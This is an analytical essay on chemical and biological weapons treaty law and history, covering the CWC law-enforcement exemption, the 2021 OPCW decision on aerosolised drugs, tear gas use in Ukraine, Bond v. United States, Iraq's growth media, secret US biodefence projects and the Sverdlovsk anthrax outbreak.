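Under the guidelines, an action counts as law enforcement only if international law authorizes the state to enforce its own laws in that place, which usually means its own territory or another state's with that state's consent. The action also must not be a method of warfare. Otherwise, a government could gas rebels in a civil war and call it law enforcement. Any use of a chemical's toxic effects against enemy combatants is a method of warfare, even if the aim is to save lives. Use against civilians is too if it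 is meant to advance a specific military objective. By this test, Russia's use of the gas was unlawful if the militants were combatants in the Chechen war.

The guidelines would allow police to use only riot control agents such as tear gas. The CWC defines these as chemicals not listed in its Schedules that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects which "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. A fentanyl aerosol that kills more than a hundred people would not meet this definition. The guidelines make one exception, which would allow states to use any chemical outside Schedule 1 for executions.

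The three men based this restriction on the types and quantities clause. They argued that if each government could decide for itself what law enforcement requires, it could stockpile almost any poison and call it police equipment. Other states would have little chance of finding out, because the duty to declare riot control agents does not cover chemicals kept for other kinds of law enforcement.

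Other governments read the exemption more broadly. The treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. Iran (2021) argued in the OPCW's Executive Council that police may therefore use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents, as long as the types and quantities suit the purpose.

Another part of the treaty supports Iran's position. The rules for Schedule 1 do not include law enforcement among the purposes for which a state may hold those chemicals. That omission would be unnecessary if police could use only riot control agents, which by definition are on no Schedule. Treaties sometimes contain redundant provisions, but on the wording alone the broader reading is at least as good as the narrower one. The case for the guidelines rests on the treaty's aim and on practicality, since outsiders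 can check whether a chemical's effects wear off quickly more easily than what a police force plans to do with it.

### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

CWC members nearly addressed incapacitating chemicals at their review conference in April 2013. According to Arms Control Law, the draft text mentioned these chemicals, but negotiators were also deadlocked over how to describe chemical attacks in Syria. One Western ambassador, unable to get new instructions from his capital, accepted compromise wording on Syria. He also agreed to drop the passage on incapacitants with Switzerland, which had sponsored it. He expected that members could return to the subject later.

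On 1 December 2021, the annual conference of OPCW members adopted a proposal led by Australia, Switzerland and the United States on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that using such chemicals as aerosols "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

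The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). That exceeded the required two-thirds of votes cast, although the 85 states in favour were fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members. Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. India, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that abstained. Syria also opposed the decision but had lost its right to vote that April.

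China, Iran, Russia and Syria set out their legal objection in Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021). They argued that the decision amended the treaty by taking away a right the treaty gives its members, and that amendments require a separate procedure. They therefore considered the decision beyond the conference's powers and without legal effect. Russia had made much the same argument against the team that investigates attacks in Syria.

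The objectors also complained that the decision did not define the chemicals it covered. Russia's envoy said there were about 10,000, many with uses in farming and medicine, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Iran pointed out that the chemicals differ widely in how dangerous they are. It accepted that fentanyls have a low safety margin but said that benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, have a high one. It added that one benzodiazepine, flunitrazepam, is less toxic than ordinary tear gas.

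Iran's point about definition is fair, since a chemical that affects the brain is not necessarily lethal. But a sedative that is safe as a pill may be unsafe as a mist, because nobody controls how much each person inhales. The decision does not restrict medical or agricultural uses, because it covers only aerosols used for law enforcement.

Even supporters of the decision described its legal force differently. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) announced that members had forbidden the practice. Quinn's summary of the conference, *OPCW*, reports that South Korea, a co-sponsor, said the decision created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. Russia, whose conduct had prompted much of the concern, was not part of that understanding.

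The decision also does not cover drugs that police deliver by dart or injection, and it does not adopt the guidelines' general rule that police may use only riot control agents. It adds no declarations or inspections, so a laboratory could still develop an aerosol and describe the work as medical research. It notes, however, that munitions specifically designed to release these aerosols would be chemical weapons, which gives inspectors a physical object to look for. Because the understanding rests on current science, members asked the OPCW's advisers to keep the subject under review.

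The decision makes it harder to defend another operation like the one in Moscow, but a government can still conceal weapons research. The State Department therefore overstated the effect of the vote when it claimed that it had effectively ended the exemption that some countries were using to hide such research.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The CWC is clearer about tear gas, which it bans as a method of warfare. But before ratification, some American officials argued that this ban on use was the only restriction, and that riot control agents were not otherwise chemical weapons. Chayes, Meselson and Smith replied that tear gas causes temporary incapacitation and is therefore a toxic chemical like any other. A stockpile of howitzer shells filled with it would be illegal even if nobody fired one, because such shells have no use in policing.

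A hand grenade is harder to classify. On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards in a trench near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something hit the ground. A soldier who went to look found a metal canister about 10 centimetres long, noticed a pungent smell and left with streaming eyes. Two days later, Ukrainian investigators collected the canister, soil from a dark splash beside it and a control sample from about 10 metres away.

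Two laboratories working separately for the OPCW found CS, a common tear gas, in the canister and the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). One laboratory also detected a trace in the control sample. OPCW staff interviewed witnesses, checked the data embedded in photographs and videos, and concluded that Ukraine had handled the samples properly. The OPCW (2025) then reported CS from three more alleged incidents, in October 2024. In a third report, the OPCW (2025) identified CS in soil where grenades had landed and, at very low levels, on the wreckage of a small drone.

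A police force could lawfully own the same grenade, containing the same chemical. Russia's declaration would not reveal a military stock either, because it need not give quantities. The evidence of a prohibited purpose is that somebody dropped the grenade from a drone into a trench on the front line. Soldiers who leave a trench to escape the gas can be shot, and Western intelligence services have found that Russian forces use it for that reason, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026).

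Russia has not claimed that the use of grenades was law enforcement. It denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The dispute is therefore about who dropped the grenades, which the OPCW has not determined. The OPCW investigators who identified attackers in Syria have no mandate to do so in Ukraine.

Ukraine carried out its own investigation, with technical help from the OPCW, and sent the results to all CWC members in November 2026. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), it was the first investigation to link CS in Ukraine to the Russian military. Its evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel showing a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. The OPCW found that Ukraine's procedures for handling the evidence met its standards, but did not itself attribute the CS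 to the Russian military.

Russia's envoy responded that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The laboratory results do not depend on the video, but the case against Russian troops is weaker without it. The Russian markings on the grenade show where it came from, but not who used it, and the guards' statement to the OPCW that they had heard the drone does not identify its operator.

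On 19 November, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered attacks in which troops dropped at least seven gas grenades near Illinka and another village between September 2024 and January 2025 (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026). No court has tried him. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop such attacks and asked for the OPCW's procedures to be used to identify those responsible.

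Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 uses of riot control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical attention after about 3,000 of them. OPCW laboratories have tested samples from only a few of these incidents.

### Bond v. United States

In 1998 the US Congress made the CWC's prohibitions part of American criminal law, copying the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word. The law applies to private individuals as well as officials and sets no minimum amount of a chemical.

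Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made her friend Myrlinda Haynes pregnant. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, Bond spread two toxic chemicals on Haynes's car door, letterbox and doorknob. She had stolen one, an arsenic compound, from her employer and bought the other online. Haynes usually noticed the powder and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

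In 2014 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bond's conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, said that nobody would ordinarily call what Bond used a chemical weapon. On the prosecutors' reading, the law would cover household detergent and stain remover if someone intended to use them to cause harm. American states normally prosecute minor assaults, and Roberts found no clear sign that Congress had meant to cover them with a law about chemical warfare. He did not rule on what the treaty itself covers.

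The other three justices agreed that Bond should win but thought the law plainly applied to her. Her chemicals were toxic and her purpose was not peaceful, which is all the definition requires. In their view, the Constitution did not allow Congress to apply the law to a crime like hers.

The three justices read the definition more faithfully, but Roberts had a practical reason to narrow it. The treaty's definition makes no distinction between Bond putting chemicals on Haynes's doorknob and the Salisbury attackers smearing poison on a door handle to kill Sergei Skripal, because in both cases somebody used a toxic chemical to hurt a person. Roberts distinguished Bond's crime from assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering, which he said the law still covers. American prosecutors must therefore prove that the chemical, used as the defendant used it, is what people would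 ordinarily call a chemical weapon, which the treaty's definition does not require.

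## Judging purpose by type and quantity: Iraq's growth media and American biodefence

Carol Anne Bond showed what her chemicals were for when she spread them on a doorknob, but a government's purpose is much harder to infer from anthrax bacteria kept in a laboratory freezer. The types and quantities clause in Article I of the BWC lets an accuser point to a mismatch between the stock and its claimed purpose without proving what officials intended.

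### What the clause leaves open

Article I gives no amounts for judging such a mismatch and no list of agents. It also does not appoint anyone to decide whether an explanation is good enough, so each government judges for itself both its own laboratories and those of other countries.

The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reproduces the declaration on the scope of Article I that members adopted at their 2006 review conference. Under it, the article covers natural agents and toxins, those that people have created or altered, and their components, whether they affect humans, animals or plants. Members also declared that releasing harmful pathogens or toxins in open-air experiments, without a peaceful justification, is inconsistent with the article. They noted that no member had yet used its right to complain to the UN Security Council, more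 than 30 years after the treaty took effect.

None of this wording sets an amount, and members have since struggled to agree on any wording at all. In 2022 a committee reviewed the treaty article by article over 11 meetings without reaching consensus, according to the BWC's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022).

*The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) defends the treaty's broad definition as future-proof and proposes applying it through a tiered risk assessment. Even if the definition never goes out of date, it may still be hard to apply to the contents of a particular freezer.

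### Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth media

Inspectors in Iraq compared types and quantities with great success in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons. Its Resolution 687 created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which could inspect sites it chose as well as those Iraq declared. As Tuzmukhamedov notes, UNSCOM operated outside the BWC, which gives no member a comparable right to enter another member's laboratories.

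Iraq at first denied having had an offensive programme. It admitted only to a small military research project at Salman Pak, where ten people had produced ten papers on three kinds of bacteria.

The inspectors doubted this partly because of what Iraq had bought. In 1988 an Iraqi import agency acquired nearly 39,000 kg of growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said they were for hospitals, which use growth media to diagnose infections. But UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in April 1995 that, by Iraq's own figures, the country's hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year.

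At 200 kg a year, 39,000 kg would last 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four to five years. The hospitals could have used at most one tonne in that time, and the other 38 tonnes would have passed their guarantee date in storage. Even if Iraq had understated its hospitals' needs tenfold, the purchase would have lasted almost 20 years.

The types of media did not fit hospital use either. Hospitals need many kinds, but the agency had bought only a few in bulk, and these did not include the ones hospitals use most. The kinds it bought in bulk were, however, suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism, which Iraq had studied in its military project.

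The packaging was also unsuitable for hospitals. Growth media deteriorate quickly once opened, so diagnostic laboratories normally buy them in packs of up to a kilogram. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. One 100 kg drum would have supplied every hospital in the country for half a year.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but inspectors found evidence of more large packages, and UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying small quantities through its own import division. It ordered kilograms of two kinds of media only months after the other agency had bought more than two tonnes of them.

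UNSCOM located about 22 tonnes of the media, still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as the area around Baghdad. Iraq had plenty left but had not resupplied the affected hospitals. It gave the inspectors documents to support part of the story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

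### From a discrepancy to an admission

In autumn 1994, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for Iraq's growth media and equipment, according to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the inspectors' reports by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, and in February 1995 they told Iraq they had concluded it had produced biological weapons. Iraq denied this, and in March it submitted a new declaration that again described ten researchers. In its April report, UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq's failure to account for its purchases left a "high risk" that it had used some of them to make agents for weapons.

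On 1 July 1995 Iraq first admitted that it had run an offensive programme, from 1986 to 1990. It had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, which it had described as an animal-feed plant. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to its own investigations. The timing is consistent with this, since the inspectors had made their case months before and no senior defector had yet exposed the programme, but UNSCOM had an interest in taking the credit. Iraq also wanted to end its international isolation, and had indicated that it would provide information if it saw progress towards that.

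The growth media exposed only part of the programme. In July Iraq still denied putting the agents into weapons, and inspectors suspected that it had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing 17 tonnes. In August Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's military industries, left the country. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration and gave a new account that included more agents, more sites and weapons. It later declared that it had filled missile warheads and aerial bombs. As in Syria, a gap in the accounts showed that the government was hiding something, but inspectors needed insiders and documents to find out what it was.

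The 39 tonnes of growth media were evidence that Iraq had made biological agents, but the media themselves were not a banned stock. The clause on types and quantities in Article I of the BWC covers agents and toxins but not the materials used to grow them, whereas the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon includes precursors.

Growth media that a state cannot account for may not be evidence of a weapons programme. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, inspectors had still not verified the use, destruction or loss of about 2,160 kg of Iraq's growth media by 2003. That amount would have supplied Iraq's hospitals for more than a decade. American-led forces invaded Iraq that year and found no stockpile of biological weapons.

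### Why amounts mean less in biology

A laboratory buys, stores and uses up growth media, so they are as easy to count as an ink maker's thiodiglycol. The bacteria that grow in them are much harder to count.

Living agents multiply, whereas making more sarin requires precursors, equipment and time. Ten doublings increase a population about a thousandfold, and twenty about a millionfold. A stock small enough for a vaccine laboratory can therefore become a large one quickly, without its owner acquiring any more of the agent. The CWC's one-tonne cap on sarin and similar chemicals limits what a state could do with its stock. An equivalent cap on bacteria would be less effective, because a state that was under the limit on the day of an inspection could soon grow far more.

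Toxins are an exception because they cannot reproduce, so the CWC's cap works for ricin as it does for sarin.

BWC members argued about whether to set quantity thresholds for biological agents while negotiating an addition to the treaty. The Ad Hoc Group, which conducted the negotiations, recorded both sides in a 2000 draft. One proposal would have set two thresholds for each listed agent. A biodefence facility would have had to make an annual declaration if it held more than the lower amount, and it could not have held more than the upper amount. The draft gave no figures, and it exempted material in day-to-day use and material for making medical, veterinary and agricultural products.

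Opponents pointed out that a facility below the threshold could exceed it within hours. They added that nobody can say how much of an agent is peaceful without knowing its purpose, and that even a tiny amount violates the treaty if its owner means to use it as a weapon. A state might also use a permitted defence stock as cover for offensive work. Supporters replied that effective verification needed thresholds, and that these would leave the ban in Article I unchanged.

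The opponents had the better case against the upper threshold, since compliance with it would have proved little. Their argument is weaker against the lower threshold, because a declaration that a laboratory holds more than a small amount of a dangerous germ gives other governments a reason to ask questions, even if the amount changes the next day.

The quantity of germs is poor evidence of purpose, so inspectors have to rely more on the circumstances around them. At Al Hakam, UNSCOM noticed that the original design included costly air filters for a building that supposedly housed animals for feeding trials. Such filters would have been useful for experiments on animals with infectious diseases. Iraq had also built the plant in great secrecy and falsified a certificate to claim that one of its fermenters was for a different site.

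UNSCOM also had to monitor many innocent sites, such as breweries and university laboratories, because they can have the right equipment to grow a weapons agent. According to FAS, the commission's 11 biological monitors were tracking 1,335 tagged pieces of equipment by 1998, and Iraq was sending declarations on 91 sites twice a year.

### Three secret American projects

Iraq's explanation for its growth media failed because it had tonnes more than the explanation could justify. The United States later faced questions about biodefence projects that involved tiny amounts of agent or none. On 4 September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed three of these projects in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept them secret.

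| Project | Agency | Work | Stated aim | Status in September 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Built and tested a model of a small Soviet-designed germ bomb | Learn how well the bomb would spread germs | Ended |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts | Learn how easily others could build one, and whether it would give off detectable signs | Completed |
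| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had created | Find out whether the American vaccine worked against it | Strain not yet made; legal reviews continuing |

The bomb model and the factory used only simulants, which are harmless substitutes for germs. The model also lacked a fuse and other parts needed to work as a weapon.

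Officials defended all three projects as threat assessment, meaning research into what an enemy might do. Article I permits "protective" purposes, and a government can hardly protect soldiers against a weapon it does not understand. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bomblet, and the agency built a copy only after failing to obtain an original. The Russian scientists had reported in a 1997 article that their strain resisted Russia's own vaccine, at least in hamsters. The United States asked for a sample, but Russia had not supplied one.

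In the 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker points out that the Biological Weapons Convention does not specify which types and quantities of biological agents a state may keep for biodefence. American guidelines from December 1975 were narrower than the practice of the 1990s. They allowed vulnerability studies and the development of masks, filters and detectors, but did not authorise creating new pathogens or ways of turning them into weapons.

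Project Jefferson shows how little guidance the word "quantities" gives. At a press briefing on the day of the revelations, a reporter asked how much of the strain the Pentagon would make. Its spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the BWC was clear about "small, limited quantities", according to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001). Article I does not contain those words. Clarke said she would try to get a better definition.

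The dispute over Jefferson was therefore about type. The strain might defeat a vaccine, which made it valuable both for testing vaccines and for attacking vaccinated troops. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) quotes Alexander Gorbovsky, an official of Russia's Munitions Agency, as saying that the treaty allows states to develop vaccines but not a new strain of anthrax. The Russian scientists who first made the strain called their experiments peaceful, but by Gorbovsky's standard they would have violated the treaty too. The American justification was reasonably specific, since testing a vaccine against a strain normally requires having the strain.

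Bacchus was the easiest project to defend under Article I because it involved neither a dangerous agent nor a weapon. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* reports the view that both Pentagon projects were permissible as defensive research, although many experts thought the three projects together violated the spirit of the treaty.

Clear Vision raised a different legal problem. Article I's exception for types and quantities justified by protective work applies only to agents and toxins, not to the ban on weapons and equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes". Critics argued that a state therefore may not build a germ bomb for any reason. According to Tucker, they reasoned that a violator could otherwise assemble every component of a biological weapon and call it defensive research.

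The CIA's lawyers replied that the project was legal because its intent was defensive. The words "for hostile purposes" give this reading some support, since nobody meant to drop the replica on an enemy. But the Soviet designers intended the original for that use, and copying a weapon's design to study it does not change what the design is for. The critics would have the better argument if the CIA had built a complete bomb. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts, which makes the case harder to decide.

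### Who decided that the work was legal

While Clear Vision was under way, several American government departments, led by a White House lawyer, reviewed the government's own projects and found no violation. After the tests ended in 2000, officials debated again whether the treaty had been violated and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the treaty forbade even a partial model, and another official said that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". The CIA ended the project that year but still insisted it was legal.

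These reviews did not cover everything. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the Nevada factory to the White House, and that President Bill Clinton was never briefed on the projects. Without knowing the extent of its own research, the government could not reliably certify that all of it was lawful.

Outside specialists were divided too. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, as calling the official reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, thought the research as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". He believed such experiments could be justified but that governments should conduct them openly.

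### The same work in another country

Some of the American officials involved admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had combined a model bomb, a germ factory and a more potent anthrax strain. A European official told Brugger the same thing and added that the revelations would help other states present questionable work as biodefence. Tucker thought the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the treaty for the same work.

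This comparison does not prove that the projects were illegal. A government's record is relevant to its purpose, and other countries had reason to be more suspicious of Iraq, which had forged documents about its growth media, than of the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969. But if the same equipment and germs are lawful in one country and unlawful in another, the types and quantities clause does little to determine whether a programme is legal. Outsiders are instead judging whether they trust the government, and Iraq and the Soviet Union had also described their weapons programmes as defensive.

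Secrecy made the American explanation harder to believe. BWC members exchange annual reports on their biodefence programmes. The United States had held up its reports as a model, yet it left out all three projects. Officials argued that publicity would help enemies. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the results of a vaccine test, which might expose a weakness, but a weaker one for concealing the test's existence.

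The revelations caused little diplomatic trouble. European governments did not protest publicly, and a week after the story appeared, terrorists attacked New York and Washington. Letters containing anthrax spores followed that autumn. By 2004 the US government was expanding its work on threat assessment, and Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran one of the programmes, offered a narrower rule for it. He said that his scientists might make germs more dangerous if they had validated information that somebody else had already done so, but not merely to see what would happen.

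Parker's rule would make a claim of protective purpose easier to test, because officials would have to identify a particular threat. It would probably have allowed the Jefferson experiment, which copied a published Russian one. However, other countries could not check the evidence if it came from secret intelligence. Tucker also doubted the value of creating hypothetical pathogens, since scientists may wrongly assume that an enemy would solve a problem as they would. He warned that an insider could smuggle a new pathogen out of the laboratory in a vial.

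Tucker proposed that the United States list every biodefence project, including classified ones, in its annual reports, but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. Other governments could then ask about a project before a newspaper exposed it, although they would still have no right to inspect the laboratory.

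## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

Whereas the United States left three biodefence projects out of its annual reports to other BWC members, the Soviet Union hid an entire weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest that any country has run. The Soviet Union hid the programme while serving, with Britain and the United States, as one of the treaty's three depositaries. Depositaries are the governments that keep the official text and record which states have joined.

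### Expansion on the eve of the treaty

The Soviet programme began in about 1928. The government decided to expand it at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written evidence for the US Congress. Soviet diplomats had submitted a draft of the BWC in August 1971, and their government signed the finished treaty in April 1972. The programme violated the treaty from March 1975, when the treaty took effect.

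The records of that decision are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructed some of the reasons for it from interviews with the programme's former scientists. One was that biologists wanted money. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West in genetic engineering, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, an adviser to the Politburo, hoped to catch up. He reportedly said that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the man who had persuaded the leadership.

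Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had given up its own biological weapons, even though President Richard Nixon had renounced them in November 1969 and journalists had watched the stockpile being destroyed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the weapons programme that American work was continuing. According to the Soviet account, the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the research to universities and companies, which a tour of a former military site could not disprove.

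American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion. Until 1971, a double agent passed Soviet intelligence false messages that the United States was still secretly developing germ weapons. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that these messages may have caused the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true if Soviet leaders had already decided to keep their weapons and then expanded the anthrax work because of the messages.

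### Biopreparat

A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the development of biotechnology for the military and created an organisation called Biopreparat. In 1974 a second edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. Biopreparat was nominally civilian and did pharmaceutical work, but it also ran much of the research for two weapons projects, code-named Ferment (weapons against people) and Ekology (weapons against animals and crops).

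The civilian programme gave Biopreparat a lawful explanation for almost everything an outsider might notice. An institute that develops vaccines needs dangerous germs, laboratory animals, secure rooms and microbiologists. Much of the civilian work was real, so a visitor who confirmed that a factory made medicines would have learned little about its other purposes. Iraq's purchases of growth media stood out because its hospitals needed so little, but the same purchases would have been much easier to explain in a country with a large pharmaceutical industry.

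The Soviet Union also relied on what Leitenberg calls mobilisation capacity. It had at least seven or eight plants that, in preparation for a major war, could together begin making thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of receiving an order. In peacetime such a plant might hold very little agent or none. An inspector applying the types and quantities clause would then have had little or no agent to assess, and the best evidence of the plant's purpose would have been a war plan held in Moscow.

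Institutions that took part still describe the work as protective. Zilinskas quotes the current director of the institute Ovchinnikov once led, who praises Ovchinnikov for persuading the leadership to fund "biosecurity programs". The director dates the government's decrees to 1973, 1981 and 1985, but Zilinskas dates the founding edict to 1971.

### Estimates of its size

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the Soviet programme. They belonged to Biopreparat and to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The military had a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

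Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Soviet programme's main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, defected to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. The Federation says that between 1,000 and 2,000 Biopreparat scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

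Figures for Biopreparat are a poor guide to the whole programme. Zilinskas noted in an earlier article that the defectors and other scientists who spoke about the programme described only its ostensibly civilian part, while the defence ministry ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. Soviet officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was illegal. Any estimate of total staff or spending therefore depends heavily on a guess about the military's share.

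The sources also disagree about how far the weapons could reach. Some accounts describe intercontinental missiles with biological warheads, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them. The bombers assigned to carry the weapons could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, so he concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China. Many of the scientists interviewed for the 2012 history also named China as a target. Zilinskas thinks planners may have considered attacking North Americans who had survived a nuclear war, which would have required a longer-range weapon than any Leitenberg found evidence of. None of the interviewees had the clearance to know the actual plans, so they could only make informed guesses about when the army meant to use the weapons.

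### An outbreak with two explanations

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. The city, now called Yekaterinburg, contained a military microbiology facility known as Compound 19. Reports of the epidemic reached Western newspapers early in 1980. American agencies suspected that anthrax spores had escaped from the compound, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

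The Soviet account, that contaminated meat caused the outbreak, was plausible. Anthrax had infected livestock in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city were dying of it that spring. The authorities also acted as if meat were the source. They burned uninspected meat at road checkpoints and put up posters warning residents not to eat it. However, fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings in the district where most patients lived, which is hard to explain if meat was the source.

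Western experts disagreed about the cause. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later helped write the guidelines on police use of toxic chemicals, advised the Central Intelligence Agency on the outbreak in 1980. In Statecraft's interview *How to catch a lab leak*, he recalls that he and an admiral at the US arms control agency thought the Soviet explanation might be right. According to textbooks, anthrax took five to seven days to develop, but people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. That seemed to fit repeated meals of infected meat better than a single cloud of spores. Meselson also noticed that four of the villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, and thought a highway might explain this.

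In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States to present their findings. They reported 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson and three of his later co-authors attended the meetings and thought the physicians' case was plausible but needed more evidence from autopsies and patient records.

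### The autopsies, the map and the wind

Some of that evidence had survived in Sverdlovsk. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but pathologists still had notes on 42 autopsies that had led to a diagnosis of anthrax. Infected meat normally causes disease in the gut, while inhaled spores cause it in the chest. In 1993 the pathologists published findings showing that the victims had inhaled the spores, which contradicted the Soviet claim that all the victims had died of intestinal anthrax.

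The autopsies could not show where the spores had come from, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues investigated in the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) describes their investigation. They began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and the autopsy notes, and removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. They added an unidentified man whose autopsy had found the disease, for a total of 66 deaths, and also identified 11 survivors.

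The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families, to find out where each patient had been in the days before falling ill. The team had both home and work addresses for 66 patients, some of whom had survived. It mapped them by where they probably spent the day and found 57 in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, a lorry driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker had jobs that might have taken them there.

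The cases of five army reservists helped to establish the date of exposure. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting on the morning of Monday 2 April. They went home every evening, so if they caught anthrax at the base, they must have done so during the day that week. The earliest recorded onset of illness was on 4 April.

The researchers then looked for a wind that matched the strip. Records from the city's airport, 10 km away, showed a northerly wind blowing along the strip for most of 2 April. The wind did not blow in that direction again before the first patient fell ill, and it did so in fewer than 2 per cent of readings for the rest of the month.

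Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages, all on an extension of the same line into the countryside. This line, which Meselson had once attributed to a highway, followed the path of the wind. The farthest village, Abramovo, was 50 km from Compound 19 and lost its first two sheep on 5 April.

He and his colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. A single release could explain even a long epidemic, because experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. Tainted meat might have explained a cluster of cases at one factory or market, but it could hardly have made people ill along the path of one day's wind, and it would not have caused disease in the chest.

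A few details fit the airborne explanation less neatly, but these gaps are small compared with the agreement between the map, the weather and the autopsies. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April. The first would be too early for airborne infection, but the team found no confirmed diagnosis of anthrax in either animal. None of the patients was under 24, and the researchers could not explain why. A Russian official objected that there should have been many more cases close to Compound 19. The team could not fully test this objection because it had not interviewed anyone inside the compound and did not know exactly where people there had been.

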